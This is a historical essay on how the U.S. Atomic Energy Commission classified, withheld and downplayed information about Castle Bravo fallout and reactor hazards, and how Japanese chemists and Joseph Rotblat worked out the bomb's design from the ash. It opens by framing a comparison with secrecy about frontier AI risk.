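# Official secrecy about nuclear hazards, its exposure, and the case of AI risk

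## What did the Atomic Energy Commission control, and how could it keep hazards secret?

The United States Atomic Energy Commission (the commission, or AEC) was the federal agency that built the country's nuclear weapons, promoted nuclear power and regulated its safety from 1947 to 1975. In the 1950s and 1960s, its officials withheld much of what they knew about the fallout (radioactive particles that come down after a nuclear explosion) from a 1954 hydrogen bomb test called Castle Bravo, and about the worst accident that a large power reactor could have. Both matters became known, and the commission lost the public's trust. This leaves open how much of the distrust and harm came from the secrecy rather than from the hazards, and whether a government that classified information about the risks of frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time) would weaken safety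 checks by outsiders.

### The Atomic Energy Acts and Restricted Data

In the *Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, the U.S. Congress created a civilian commission of five members and gave it ownership of all fissionable material, the uranium and plutonium that can sustain a chain reaction, and of nearly every plant able to produce it. Congress also kept the "comprehensive, rigid controls" on information from the Manhattan Project, the Army's wartime programme to build the bomb, according to *Security Classification of Information*.

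The main legal category in those controls was Restricted Data. It covered all data on making or using atomic weapons, producing fissionable material, and using that material to generate power, except what the commission decided it could publish without harm to "the common defense and security". Such data was secret from the moment it existed until an official decided to release it, whereas secrecy rules usually protect a paper only after an official decides that it needs protection. Anyone who wanted access first had to pass an FBI investigation of "character, associations, and loyalty". A person who passed the data on with reason to believe that it would help a foreign nation risked ten years in prison, and one who did so intending to injure the United States risked death.

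The definition did not depend on whether the information was dangerous to release. It plainly covered design information, meaning what would help someone build a weapon. It could also cover hazard information, meaning what is known about how a technology can cause harm, how severe that harm would be and how likely it is, whenever the harm came from using a bomb or running a reactor.

Congress loosened the system with the *Atomic Energy Act of 1954*, which let private companies build and run reactors under licence. Walker and Wellock (2010), in *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009*, attribute the change more to the Cold War than to a need for electricity, because officials feared that Britain or the Soviet Union would take the lead in civilian reactors and wanted to show that the atom had peaceful uses. The act kept Restricted Data but told the commission to review the category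 continuously and release what it could publish "without undue risk". It also added "public understanding" to the reasons for spreading technical information, which in the 1946 law had included only scientific progress. Restricted Data could still include information about hazards, since the act listed "health and safety" among the kinds of Restricted Data that the President could let the commission share with friendly governments.

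A clause in the 1954 Act denied the commission any power to restrict information beyond what the law gave it. Officials who wanted to keep an unclassified document from the public therefore had to find some other ground.

### Three jobs and two watchers

From 1954 the commission made and tested nuclear weapons, promoted nuclear power, and had to protect the public from the hazards of nuclear plants. Members of Congress had considered separate agencies for promotion and safety, but both would have needed the same few trained people. *Controlling the Atom* (Mazuzan and Walker 1984), a history of early nuclear regulation, reports that Willard Libby, one of the commissioners, told his colleagues in early 1955 that the great danger was atomic power being "killed aborning by unnecessary regulation". Walker and Wellock judge that one agency could not reconcile the three jobs, and that the commission's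 preference for its military and promotional work gradually weakened its credibility on safety. The arrangement also affected secrecy, because the people who wanted reactors built decided which doubts about reactors the public would hear.

The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy was one of two bodies close enough to the commission to check it. By its own account, it was organised on 2 August 1946, the day after President Truman signed the first Act. Its members came from both the House and the Senate, and the 1954 Act required the commission to keep it "fully and currently informed". The rest of Congress usually deferred to it. The committee was not neutral, however, as its Democratic majority complained mainly that the commission was developing nuclear power too slowly.

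The other body was the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards (the Safeguards Committee), a panel of part-time experts from universities and industry. It grew out of a committee that the commission set up in 1947 under the physicist Edward Teller. Reactor safety could not be learned by trial and error, so Teller's group analysed designs on paper. It asked each designer to imagine the worst possible accident and build in equipment to prevent it. If the group's members could then think of a worse plausible accident, they rejected the designer's analysis as inadequate. Teller recalled that friends called the group the "Committee for Reactor Prevention". But it only gave advice on technical hazards, and the commissioners kept for themselves the decision on how much risk to accept for the sake of the programme.

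### Three means of secrecy

The commission's officials kept hazards secret from the public in three ways, which differed in legal force and in how an outsider could get past them.

Classification legally bars people from giving information to anyone without a government security clearance and a need to know, and Restricted Data was its strictest form. Before 1954, even the electric companies that the government hoped to interest in nuclear power could not get this data. Their spokesmen told the Joint Committee in 1953 that industry could make no progress until Congress eased the limits on sharing technical data.

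Withholding means keeping an unclassified document from the public by not finishing, publishing or acknowledging it. In October 1956 the commission adopted a rule on which papers in reactor licensing cases it would open to the public. The rule had ten exceptions, one of which covered memoranda, reports and staff papers on any subject that officials had written for use inside the government. No law made such papers secret, and a person who got hold of one could generally repeat its contents.

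The commission could mislead the public without hiding any documents. In the fallout debate, Mazuzan and Walker write, the commission hurt its own credibility by "consistently placing the most benign interpretation on available information". They grant that it paid for important research and published a great deal of data, and that most scientists thought the existing levels of fallout fairly insignificant. But officials misled people by sounding certain. They passed over what nobody yet knew about the effects of radiation and left critics to announce much of the worrying news.

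Specialists argued in units that did not help the public judge the hazards. A megaton is the energy released by exploding a million tons of TNT. A roentgen measures exposure to X-rays or gamma rays by the electric charge they produce in air. A rem measures the dose to a human body, weighted for the harm that each kind of radiation does. For gamma rays, one roentgen is roughly one rem. Walker and Wellock report that in 1934 an American expert committee advised a limit of 0.1 roentgen a day for radiation workers, and that by 1948 specialists had halved it, to 0.3 roentgen in a six-day week. By then they had also given up the idea that any dose was certifiably safe.

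In the case of Castle Bravo, officials classified information, withheld unclassified papers and made misleading reassurances. In the case of reactor accidents, they mainly withheld papers and made misleading statements. The document at issue was an unpublished 1964–65 update of WASH-740, the commission's 1957 estimate of what a major reactor accident could do.

### The Fermi reactor dispute

The clearest early case of the commission withholding information began in Michigan. In January 1956 the Power Reactor Development Company, a group of utilities led by Detroit Edison, asked the commission for a permit to build a reactor at Lagoona Beach on Lake Erie, about thirty miles from both Detroit and Toledo. The reactor, named after the physicist Enrico Fermi, was to be a fast breeder, which makes at least as much new fuel as it burns. Its coolant was liquid sodium, which can burn or explode on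 contact with air or water. Engineers knew far less about this type than about reactors cooled with ordinary water.

They did know that a breeder's core could melt. The government had one small experimental breeder, in Idaho, and on 29 November 1955 part of its core melted during a test. In a core melt, the fuel gets hot enough to liquefy, and because radioactive by-products keep giving off heat after the chain reaction stops, it may melt through the bottom of the reactor vessel. The Idaho accident took about two seconds. The operators had expected some danger and taken precautions, but one of them misunderstood an order and used the slower of two shutdown methods.

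On 6 June 1956 the Safeguards Committee sent the commission's general manager its view of the Michigan plan. It had seen no facts or calculations showing that the reactor would be unsafe. But it found "insufficient information available at this time" to give assurance that the company could run the plant there without danger to the public, and it doubted that experiments could settle the matter on the company's schedule. It was also unsure about the containment, the gastight building meant to hold in radioactive material if the reactor vessel fails. Nobody had shown that the building would survive the kind of accident a core melt might set off. The committee wanted a larger research programme and, if that did not answer the question, a true prototype first.

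The public learned of the letter by accident. At a budget hearing on 28 June, the commission's chairman, Lewis Strauss, tried to prove that private industry was moving quickly by mentioning that he would attend the groundbreaking on 8 August, although his agency had not yet decided on the permit. The next day another commissioner, Thomas Murray, read the advisers' conclusions into the record to argue for more research money. Murray also went to see Senator Clinton Anderson, the chairman of the Joint Committee, who already disliked Strauss. Anderson had heard nothing about the letter and asked for a copy.

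The commissioners discussed the request on 11 July with Murray absent. According to Mazuzan and Walker, who drew on the agency's records, they argued that release would set a precedent, that advisers would write less frankly if they expected publication, and that companies would worry about the confidentiality of their own applications, but not that the letter was classified. Harold Price, who ran the licensing staff, added that the letter would mislead anyone who read nothing else. He had changed his own reading of it after talking to the committee's members.

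Price had a point, because the letter was a compromise that did not show how much the committee's members differed in their confidence. Harvey Brooks, the Harvard engineer who led the committee's work on fast reactors, told the staff that he was about 95% confident that the proposed experiments would give the needed assurance, while some colleagues were as low as 50%. But that disagreement was a reason to publish an explanation with the letter, and the commission did not do that either.

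On 13 July the commission sent Senator Anderson the letter and asked his committee to treat it as "administratively confidential". The Joint Committee's staff director returned it the same day because Anderson would not accept it on those terms. Anderson insisted that people living near reactors, and their state and local governments, had a right to know about the hazards. The commission later explained that it had requested confidentiality but not required it, and the Joint Committee dropped that argument.

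Senator Anderson told G. Mennen Williams, the governor of Michigan, where the reactor would be built, the gist of the advisers' warning. Williams then asked the commission for their report. Although the commission was responsible for the safety of Michigan's residents, its general manager refused, and instead offered Williams the public parts of the company's application and a meeting about safety.

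The licensing staff was more hopeful than the advisers, and the company had now promised to carry out many of the tests they wanted. On 2 August (Walker and Wellock's date), the commissioners approved the permit by three votes to one, with Murray against. They added the word "conditional" to stress that the company could not operate the reactor until it had resolved the safety questions. The condition had a real effect, because the law required a separate operating licence later. Murray asked that the press release mention the split vote, but his three colleagues declined.

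Labour unions with members around Detroit and Toledo petitioned on 31 August to suspend the permit, and the commission released the letter on 9 October. By then Anderson's staff was studying the whole licensing system and asking for the advisers' reports on two other reactors, which the commission again resisted releasing. Strauss argued that weapons testing also involved public health and safety, so releasing the reports might set a precedent that obliged the commission to give Congress sensitive papers on testing. Another commissioner, Harold Vance, had come to favour release. He told his colleagues that a large part of the public thought the agency needlessly secretive, and that withholding safety reports amounted to telling people to rely on the commission's judgement alone.

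The commission had argued about frankness on the advisers' behalf, so Strauss had the general manager ask them. They agreed that Congress should have the reports it wanted, although a majority did not want release to become customary. Their answer supported secrecy less than the commissioners had assumed, but it did not fully refute the commission's argument, because the advisers had not agreed to routine publication under their names. The commission gave Congress the reports and said this set no precedent.

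Anderson wanted legal requirements instead of favours from the commission. In March 1957 he introduced a bill that would establish the Safeguards Committee in law, have it review every application for a power or test reactor, and make its reports public. The bill would also require the commission to hold a public hearing on each application. The commission disliked all these measures. Its officials predicted delay and blander advice, and pointed out that they had already begun to publish staff summaries and offer hearings on request. Anderson got the measures passed by attaching them to the Price-Anderson bill, which provided accident insurance for reactor owners and which the commission badly wanted. President Eisenhower signed the combined law on 2 September 1957.

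The advisers could now warn the public as well as the commission, but they could not stop a reactor. Representative Chet Holifield, the Joint Committee's lone dissenter on the bill, proposed that an adverse report should block a licence, but the House rejected the proposal by a wide margin. The disclosure rules applied only to the Safeguards Committee's reports and to licensing hearings. They did not affect secrecy about bomb tests or require the commission to publish accident studies it ordered for its own use.

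## What did officials withhold about the fallout from Castle Bravo?

Three years before Congress passed those disclosure rules, the commission classified much of what it knew about the worst radiation accident in American nuclear testing. On 1 March 1954, the commission and the armed forces exploded a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll in the Marshall Islands. The test, code-named Bravo, was the first in a series called Castle. The United States governed the islands as a United Nations trust territory.

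### The explosion and the people downwind

A hydrogen bomb uses an ordinary atomic explosion to fuse light atoms, which releases far more energy. The first American device of this kind, which the commission tested in November 1952, weighed 82 tons and needed bulky refrigeration equipment. Bravo used a solid fuel, lithium deuteride, that needed no refrigeration. It yielded fifteen megatons. Scientists had thought six megatons the most likely yield, according to Hewlett and Holl's *A History of the United States Atomic Energy Commission*, the agency's official history.

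As of 2014, the government had still not declassified its explanation of the error, according to the National Security Archive's *60th Anniversary of Castle BRAVO Nuclear Test* (2014), a guide to the declassified documents. The usual explanation concerns the lithium in the bomb's fuel. The designers relied on neutrons turning one form of it, lithium-6, into tritium, a heavy form of hydrogen that fuses easily. But fast neutrons also make tritium from the other form, lithium-7, which made up 60% of the lithium in Bravo. In the discussion under Wellerstein's *Castle Bravo revisited* (2013), a reader quotes the historian Lorna Arnold as writing that the designers ignored the lithium-7 reaction. Wellerstein, also a historian, doubts that they simply overlooked it. He thinks they were unsure how well lithium-7 would burn and did not expect much from it.

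The high yield was only one cause of the heavy fallout. Ten of the fifteen megatons came from fission, Wellerstein notes, and fission produces most of the radioactive by-products. The device also stood on a coral reef, and its fireball sucked up about ten million tons of pulverised coral. The by-products stuck to grains heavy enough to fall within hours, while they were still intensely radioactive. When a fireball stays clear of the ground, the by-products condense into dust so fine that most of its radioactivity decays before it lands.

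Fallout soon reached the task force's ships, thirty miles south of Bikini, where instruments measured as much as 25 roentgens an hour in the deck drains. Officers moved the ships away and kept the crews below deck for more than four hours. But the main cloud drifted slightly north of east, towards inhabited atolls and a Japanese fishing boat, the *Fukuryu Maru* or *Lucky Dragon*, and help took longer to reach the people there.

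| Group | People | Dose as computed by 19 March 1954 | Later estimate | Left the area or reached port |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US servicemen on Rongerik | 28 | 40–98 roentgens | – | 2 March |
| Islanders on Rongelap | 64 | 100–130 roentgens | 175 rad | 3 March |
| Islanders on Ailinginae | 18 | 80 roentgens | 69 rad | 3 March |
| Islanders on Utirik | 154 | 17 roentgens | 14 rad | 4 March |
| Crew of the *Lucky Dragon* | 23 | – | 290 roentgens | 14 March |

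The figures for the crew's dose come from the National Security Archive and the other doses from Hewlett and Holl. The islander counts add up to the official total of 236, although *The Bravo Accident*, a later account, gives 239. A rad is a unit of absorbed radiation energy, and one roentgen of gamma rays gives roughly one rad. The task force's limit for its own people was 3.9 roentgens, and the Rongelap islanders received about 45 times that. Their blood counts fell, and they suffered temporary hair loss, skin lesions and bleeding under the skin. The people of Utirik went home in June 1954, and those of Rongelap in June 1957.

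The fishermen's dose is the least certain. In April 1954, Merril Eisenbud, who ran the commission's health and safety laboratory, cited estimates of about 70 roentgens but thought the true figure could be twice, ten times or even a hundred times as high.

### The first announcement

The commission announced the evacuation on 11 March, a week after it ended. That afternoon, according to the minutes of the Atomic Energy Commission's *Meeting No. 966* (1954), the commissioners discussed a draft of the announcement at length and decided to send it to Strauss, their chairman, for approval. The commission told the public that 28 Americans and 236 residents had gone to Kwajalein, another of the Marshall atolls, "according to plan as a precautionary measure" during "routine atomic tests". It acknowledged that they had been "unexpectedly exposed to some radioactivity", but said that there were no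 burns and that all were reported well.

The words "routine" and "precautionary" hid the fact that a bomb with two and a half times its expected yield had just made several atolls unsafe to live on. The commission also gave no doses and did not mention a hydrogen bomb. Other parts of the announcement were defensible. There was a plan of sorts, because the scientists had insisted before the test that the armed forces prepare for an emergency evacuation. The line about burns may have been true when the commission issued it, because radiation burns can take days or weeks to appear. Within eight days the task force's commander, General Percy Clarkson, had recorded the first doses in the table, but the commission did not correct its announcement.

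The armed forces tried to keep personnel from publicly correcting the official statement. In *Press Release* (1954), Air Force major James Montgomery sent the statement to units at the test site with a warning from the Pacific command to make nothing public beyond the official releases, whether in "statements, letters, interviews or conversations". The command was worried about the *Honolulu Star-Bulletin*, which had offered $25 for the best report on the coming hydrogen bomb blast.

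### What the Japanese doctors asked for

The commission lost control of the story when the *Lucky Dragon* returned to port. Its crew had seen a flash, heard an explosion and later watched white powder fall on the deck like snow. On the way home they developed nausea and skin irritation, and their hair fell out. They did not report this by radio because they feared that the Americans might detain them or even sink the boat. They reached the port of Yaizu on 14 March, and the commission learned about them from news reports the next day.

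The commissioners offered help at once. John Morton, who directed the American study of atomic bomb survivors in Hiroshima, reached Tokyo with a medical team on 18 March, and Eisenbud followed a few days later. The Japanese doctors wanted to know what was in the ash, because they believed it had exposed their patients to a new type of radiation, which they could not treat properly without knowing its source. They also asked publicly how to remove strontium-90, a long-lived by-product of fission, from bone marrow.

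The Americans refused to tell the doctors anything about the bomb's design or the content of the fallout. According to Hewlett and Holl, the commission feared that the composition of the ash would reveal that a bomb with dry fuel had worked. The American experts assured the doctors that they did not need the information. This was plausible for radiation that had struck the men from outside, since the total dose mattered most, but much less so for particles they had breathed in or swallowed. The commission explained a year later that radioactive strontium collects in bone and radioactive iodine in the thyroid gland, so a doctor had good reason to ask which elements were present.

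Cooperation soon broke down on both sides. The Japanese did not let Eisenbud examine the fishermen and gave him urine samples only after much persuasion. Eisenbud thought they did not want to appear dependent on American help. The Japanese government later said the patients feared becoming "experimental material". The American embassy rejected that explanation, but the fear had some basis. Hewlett and Holl report that the Americans were disappointed to lose the chance of a full study of men who had lived for two weeks amid high radiation. The armed forces were already studying the exposed Marshall Islanders under a secret directive included in the National Security Archive's *Castle BRAVO at 70* (2024).

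Embassy officials also objected when the doctors complained publicly, and demanded that the Japanese government correct them. On 30 April Tamaki Uemura, the president of Japan's Young Women's Christian Association, wrote to Mamie Eisenhower, the president's wife, to protest. By then the secret was already getting out, because Japanese scientists had ash from the boat, no Japanese law classified atomic information, and newspapers were printing what the scientists found.

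### Strauss's press conference

President Eisenhower declined to discuss Bravo on 17 March. A week later he said only that Strauss, who had gone to the Pacific to watch the second Castle shot, had sent word that reports of injuries were exaggerated. On 31 March Strauss met reporters alongside the president. He handed out the *Statement by Lewis L. Strauss* (1954) but did not read it word for word, so his remarks in the White House transcript, *President Eisenhower's Press and Radio Conference* (1954), differ from it in places.

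Strauss denied that the task force had exposed anyone on purpose, and Wellerstein finds no real evidence that it had. But Strauss was wrong about the fishing boat, which he said "must have been well within the danger area" because its skipper had reportedly heard the explosion six minutes after seeing the flash. Four days before Strauss said this, the Japanese government had given the American ambassador, John Allison, a detailed account of the boat's movements. The Embassy of Japan's *Aide-Memoire* (1954), written on 12 April to correct Strauss, puts the boat 19 miles outside the danger area at the time of the flash and 26 miles outside when the ash fell. The National Security Archive puts it 14 miles outside.

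The timing of the sound also counts against Strauss's claim that the boat was inside the zone. The Japanese investigators found that the crew heard the explosion after seven or eight minutes. Sound travels about eleven nautical miles a minute, so the boat would have been 77 to 88 nautical miles away. Hewlett and Holl place it at 82. Even Strauss's figure of six minutes would put the boat about 66 nautical miles from the explosion, beyond the zone's eastern edge at about 60. Hewlett and Holl call his remark a "clearcut misstatement". They suspect that he rejected the evidence because he believed, as he privately told the White House press secretary, James Hagerty, that the boat was probably a "Red spy ship". American officials asked Japan about the crew's politics, and the Japanese Foreign Ministry found no communist connections.

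Strauss also wrongly told reporters that the zone marked where ships and aircraft faced a hazard. Planners had drawn it mainly to keep foreign observers away. They had run its eastern edge just short of Rongelap and Ailinginae, on the advice of the Department of the Interior, because including those atolls would have required moving the inhabitants out for the whole test series.

Strauss blamed the exposures on the wind, which he said had shifted south of the forecast. He may have believed this, although forecasters had downgraded the outlook to "unfavorable" at midnight before the shot. Thomas Kunkle and Byron Ristvet, who reviewed the accident for the Defense Threat Reduction Agency in 2013, rejected this explanation. According to the National Security Archive's summary of their findings, the cloud threw so much coral so high that it came down nearby, much as ash does from a volcano. Strauss's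 written text placed the islands in the "path" of the fallout, but he changed this to "edge" when he spoke.

Strauss told reporters that General Clarkson had "promptly evacuated" the islanders, but the ships did not reach Rongelap until two days after the explosion. He said that he had visited the islanders on Kwajalein, that they "appeared to me to be well and happy", and that the medical staff expected no illness. He got a laugh by mentioning that the islanders had named a baby girl after his wife and that he had given the baby ten pigs. He did not mention any radiation dose. Clarkson's memorandum was twelve days old by then. It does not prove that Strauss knew the dose figures, but he had just come from Clarkson's command.

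Strauss's account of the fishermen was also flawed. He complained that the Japanese had not let Americans make a "proper clinical examination". The Japanese Embassy replied that Morton had examined crew members on 19 and 20 March. Morton's team had examined two of the men fully but could not get the same access to most of the others, so both sides were partly right. Strauss attributed the skin lesions to chemicals in the coral rather than radioactivity, although the men also had hair loss and nausea. He compared their blood counts with those of the American weathermen, whom he described to reporters as fit for duty.

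By 8 May the commission's own medical staff were much less hopeful, judging it "unwise to assume at this point that all will recover", and officials began drafting a statement in case a crew member died. The commission sent the assessment to the Joint Committee and asked it to keep the matter quiet, because publicity would have "unfavorable repercussions". One of the crew, Aikichi Kuboyama, died of liver disease in September. The National Security Archive says radiation possibly made the disease worse, and Kunkle and Ristvet suggest his treatment may have contributed.

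In his written text, Strauss also said that Food and Drug Administration (FDA) inspectors had found no radioactivity in any shipment of fish from the Pacific. He had no reason to doubt them. But in July an FDA official told the State Department that a West Coast cannery had found three radioactive tuna from Japan. The department decided not to tell even its own embassy in Tokyo.

Strauss openly withheld the bomb's exact yield. He said it was "about double" the estimate but called the number of megatons "a matter of military secrecy". When a reporter asked what a hydrogen bomb could do, he answered that it could "take out a city", and added that this meant any city, including the New York metropolitan area. The remark made headlines across the country.

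### The secret map and the fallout report

Another reporter asked what would be left of Washington if a bomb like Bravo exploded there. Strauss said he might not know for a month or two but would like to give the answer when he had it. On 24 May one of the commission's generals, Kenneth Fields, showed the commissioners a diagram of Bravo's fallout laid over the eastern United States. A person who stayed in the open around Washington and Baltimore would receive 5,000 roentgens over a lifetime. The dose would exceed 1,000 in Philadelphia and 500 in New York, where it would be enough to kill half the people fully exposed. The commission classified the diagram as secret, and few people beyond the commissioners saw it.

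The commission took nearly nine more months to publish anything comparable. On 10 December, Strauss (1954) wrote to Eisenhower that the commission had prepared a statement on fallout, and argued that the best answer to alarming leaks was "to put the full facts forward with frankness". The Secretary of State, John Foster Dulles, wanted to wait until negotiations in NATO were over, and Strauss agreed. On 17 December, Strauss told reporters that his staff was studying fallout and that he hoped to release information later. He did not tell them that a statement was ready but delayed because of the NATO negotiations.

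The National Security Council (1955), the president's senior advisers on defence and foreign policy, discussed the release on 3 February. Eisenhower worried that Americans might first learn the facts from the British government, which planned its own statement for 15 February. Strauss reported that civil defence officials had been "screaming for months" for such a document. But Robert Cutler, who handled national security affairs for the president, feared that several announcements at once would "snowball the sense of danger", and Joseph Dodge, a former budget director, thought the public would demand more money for civil defence. Eisenhower answered that his administration had "woefully underplayed" civil defence. The council approved the release but told other agencies to hold back any announcements of their own.

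*The Effects of High-Yield Nuclear Explosions* (Strauss, 1955) came out on 15 February 1955, fifty weeks after the test. It acknowledged that fallout had contaminated about 7,000 square miles so heavily that survival there might have depended on leaving or taking shelter. The commission admitted that some of the information had been classified until then. It also advised that a basement would cut the radiation to about a tenth of the outdoor level, and a cellar under three feet of earth to about one five-thousandth.

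On Rongelap Atoll, measurements indicated a dose over the first 36 hours of 2,300 roentgens in the north-west but only 150 farther south. The islanders lived at the southern end, a few miles from a dose that would certainly have killed them. The commission's report did not reveal this, because it left out the injured islanders and fishermen altogether. It stated correctly that nobody had been in the deadliest zone, and it repeated the story of an "unexpected shift" in the wind.

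The report was most reassuring about small doses far from the tests. The commission put the average American's exposure from all tests so far at about a tenth of a roentgen, roughly one chest X-ray. It acknowledged a "wide range of admissible opinion" on damage to later generations, but said that radioactive strontium in the soil would have to increase many thousand times before anyone noticed an effect. In *Preliminary Report on Overseas Reaction to the AEC Report*, Staats (1955) circulated officials' finding that the release had been "designed to dispel, not to cause hysteria", and had worked everywhere but Japan. Critics there noticed at once that the report left out the fishermen and the people of Rongelap.

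Strauss never conceded that he had held anything back. A March 1959 note in the files of the Atomic Energy Commission (1959) lists points he gave Hagerty for answering such charges. Strauss said the 1954 press conference had been "a full disclosure" of "everything that was known", although he had refused to give the bomb's yield there.

### Security reasons and public opinion

Protecting the bomb's design was a real security reason for some of the secrecy. Before the test, planners had warned that Soviet ships might collect fallout and learn from it how the bomb worked, and outside scientists soon showed that such analysis was possible. This justified secrecy about the fuel and the yield, and it explains the refusal to describe the ash, whatever harm that refusal did to the patients. Eisenhower had the same concern in February 1955, when he questioned printing so many specific figures on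 the size of weapons. But protecting the design did not justify everything the commission withheld. In 1955 it published doses at measured distances without giving the yield, so it evidently thought it could release doses without revealing the design. The position of a fishing boat would also have revealed nothing about the design.

Security was a weaker reason for hiding that the United States had a hydrogen bomb at all. After the 1952 test Eisenhower, then president-elect, saw no reason to tell the Russians anything, and in October 1953 he required officials to clear any remark about thermonuclear weapons with Strauss. By then the Soviet Union had tested a device that got part of its explosive energy from fusion. The National Security Archive reports that the administration also wanted to keep words like "hydrogen" and "thermonuclear" out of public discussion, which had more to do with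 public opinion at home than with what the Soviets knew. Wellerstein thinks that Bravo became so famous that the government had to admit it had the weapon. Strauss spoke freely of hydrogen bombs on 31 March 1954, while the test series was still running, which suggests that their existence was no longer much of a military secret.

Officials also kept secrets to protect relations with Japan, and there too they worried mainly about public opinion. Ambassador Allison wanted to pay compensation quickly to avoid bad publicity. The United States gave Kuboyama's widow a million yen, about $2,800, and in January 1955 it paid Japan $2 million for losses from Bravo and other tests. Withholding information about the contaminated tuna from the Tokyo embassy did not protect any weapons secrets.

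The wish to continue testing combined both kinds of reason for secrecy. On 20 April, representatives of the Marshall Islanders petitioned the United Nations to stop the tests or at least make them safer. The Indian prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, had also called for a halt. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the American armed forces, opposed a moratorium in a secret memorandum of 30 April, arguing that the Soviet Union could use it to catch up and then break it. This was a military argument for testing, but it supported secrecy about the injuries only if officials feared that the public and America's allies would turn against the tests once they knew. No document in the National Security Archive's guide gives that reasoning for the March 1954 statements, but officials did think in those terms. In a memorandum that summer, Mason Sears, who represented the United States on the United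 Nations council for trust territories, warned that the country could lose the support of close allies if there were another accident like Bravo. In their reply to the islanders' petition, the commission and the State Department defended the tests as serving "general peace and security" and maintained that there was no medical reason to expect permanent effects on the islanders' general health.

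## How did outsiders work out what Bravo had released?

The commission refused to tell the Japanese doctors what was in the ash, but a chemist with a sample of the fallout could work that out without a security clearance. Japanese laboratories did so within weeks. By October 1954 a physicist in London had used their results to deduce how the bomb worked.

### The ash from the *Lucky Dragon*

On 16 March 1954, two days after the boat reached port, officials in Osaka asked Yasushi Nishiwaki, a radiation biophysicist at the city's medical college, to check the tuna in the central market for radiation. His Geiger counter reacted so strongly that he took a train to Yaizu that night with his wife, Jane. He measured the boat the next day, then wrote to the commission's chairman to ask which radioactive elements the bomb had produced, so that doctors could treat the crew. According to Tokyo Tech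 Museum and Archives' *Scientist Yasushi Nishiwaki in the Nuclear Age*, he got no reply.

Scientists in Tokyo, Kyoto, Shizuoka, Osaka and Kanazawa began their own studies and shared results by telephone (Okuaki, 2019, *How Japanese scientists confronted the U.S. and Japanese governments*). Kenjiro Kimura's laboratory at the University of Tokyo started on 18 March, at the request of the university hospital. Kimura, Minami and colleagues combined two methods of separating the elements in the ash (1954, *Radiochemical Analysis of "Bikini Ashes" fallen on Board the No.5 Fukuryu Maru*). They added non-radioactive elements as carriers, because a trace of radioactive strontium too small to weigh will follow non-radioactive strontium through each chemical step. They also used an ion-exchange resin, which holds some elements more tightly than others and so releases them one after another.

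By 31 March, the day of Strauss's press conference, the chemists had detected 17 nuclides (kinds of atom, each with its own number of protons and neutrons) and measured the group of metals that includes strontium. Okuaki puts the total after a month at 27 nuclides. Most were fission products, but the chemists also found uranium-237, and plutonium that left tracks on a photographic plate. The ash was mainly calcium hydroxide, which forms when heat turns coral to lime and the lime takes up water. That alone indicated that the fireball had touched a reef.

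At Kyoto University, Shimizu, Akagi and colleagues (1954), in *Survey on the Radioactive Contamination of the No. 5 Fukuryu Maru*, estimated the crew's dose from readings they took on board with a British-made monitor. The radioactivity of mixed fission products falls roughly as a power of the time since the explosion, so one late reading gives an estimate for every earlier hour. Kimura's group had found a power of −1.37. If R is the gamma-ray reading on 19 March, 444 hours after the explosion, the dose between the sixth hour and the boat's return at hour 318 is

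∫ R (444/t)^1.37 dt, from t = 6 to t = 318.

A reading of 60 milliroentgens an hour would therefore mean about 270 roentgens. The Kyoto group knew that rain, spray and scrubbing had removed some of the ash, and they had several decay rates to choose from. They settled on a probable average of 200 to 500 roentgens, a range that includes the later estimate of 290.

Strauss had told the public that the ocean posed no danger, but Okuaki, drawing on the historian Toshihiro Higuchi, writes that the commission did not yet have the data to know that. It had sampled a large area in which any radioactivity would be very dilute. Japan's Fisheries Agency sent a research ship, the *Shunkotsu Maru*, on a 51-day voyage around Bikini. Its scientists returned on 4 July with the first survey of how far the contamination had spread. By November Japanese inspectors had condemned more than 450 tons of fish.

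### What the uranium-237 meant

Nishiwaki took the Japanese findings to Europe in July 1954. Groups in Osaka that opposed the hydrogen bomb paid for the trip, according to *Reporting to Europe the suffering from radiation exposure* (Yamazaki, 2013). At a conference in Liège at the end of August, he met Joseph Rotblat, a Polish-born physicist. Rotblat had worked on the atomic bomb at Los Alamos until December 1944 and had since moved into medical physics at a London hospital. Nishiwaki gave him a memo estimating the radioactivity of the dust on the boat and told him about the uranium-237.

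Rotblat had understood a hydrogen bomb to have only two stages, the atomic trigger and the fusion fuel. Fusion does not make fission products, so such a bomb might have a thousand times the blast and heat of an ordinary atomic bomb with hardly more fallout. Rotblat recalled in an interview for the National Security Archive that he had been led to expect this. But Nishiwaki's figures showed far more fission products than a trigger could have made.

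The uranium-237 explained where the rest had come from. It has a half-life of 6.75 days, so none of it survives in nature and the explosion must have created it. It forms when a fast neutron strikes uranium-238, which makes up more than 99% of natural uranium, and two neutrons come out:

neutron + uranium-238 → uranium-237 + 2 neutrons

A neutron needs about six million electronvolts to turn uranium-238 into uranium-237. Few neutrons from fission have that much energy, but the fusion of tritium with deuterium, another heavy form of hydrogen, releases neutrons with about fourteen million. *ビキニ原爆被災事件から半世紀*, a retrospective by the Japanese radiochemist Yamamoto, attributes roughly 20% of the ash's radioactivity to uranium-237, plus or minus ten percentage points. Fusion neutrons had evidently struck a great deal of uranium-238. Neutrons that fast also split uranium-238, which slower ones rarely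 do. Rotblat concluded that the designers had surrounded the fusion fuel with ordinary uranium, and that its fission had produced most of the fallout and much of the explosive energy. He called the device a fission-fusion-fission bomb.

The inference depended on the chemists having identified uranium-237 correctly. They were unusually well placed to do so, because Kimura had helped to discover it before the war. In about 1995, Yamamoto checked their work by looking for neptunium-237, which forms when uranium-237 decays and lasts for millions of years. He found some on palm fibre from the boat's fishing gear and calculated that the uranium-237 had originally been about 17,000 times as radioactive as the plutonium. Kimura's group had put the ratio at 50,000, plus or minus 35,000, in 1954, so the two results agree, although the earlier margin was wide.

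Rotblat reached his conclusion in October 1954, according to the chronology in Hiroshima Peace Media Center's *Late Japanese physicist stirred international opinion against nuclear weapons*, but did not publish it until 1955. He recalled that people tried to stop him, and that he decided to publish when the commission compared the fallout over America to a chest X-ray. He worked in a hospital and knew how large that dose was. The commission had also revealed part of the answer by describing Bravo's residue as "fission products", a hint that Time's *The U-Bomb* noted. In May 1955 John Cockcroft, who directed Britain's atomic research laboratory, wrote openly in *Nature* that a hydrogen bomb made 100 to 1,000 times more radioactive products than an atomic bomb (*Radiological Hazards*, Cockcroft 1955).

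### Fallout doses as design information

The quantity of fission products determines how dangerous the fallout is. It also shows how much of the bomb's energy came from fission, because each megaton of fission makes about the same amount of fission products. Anyone who measured the hazard therefore also learned something about the bomb's design.

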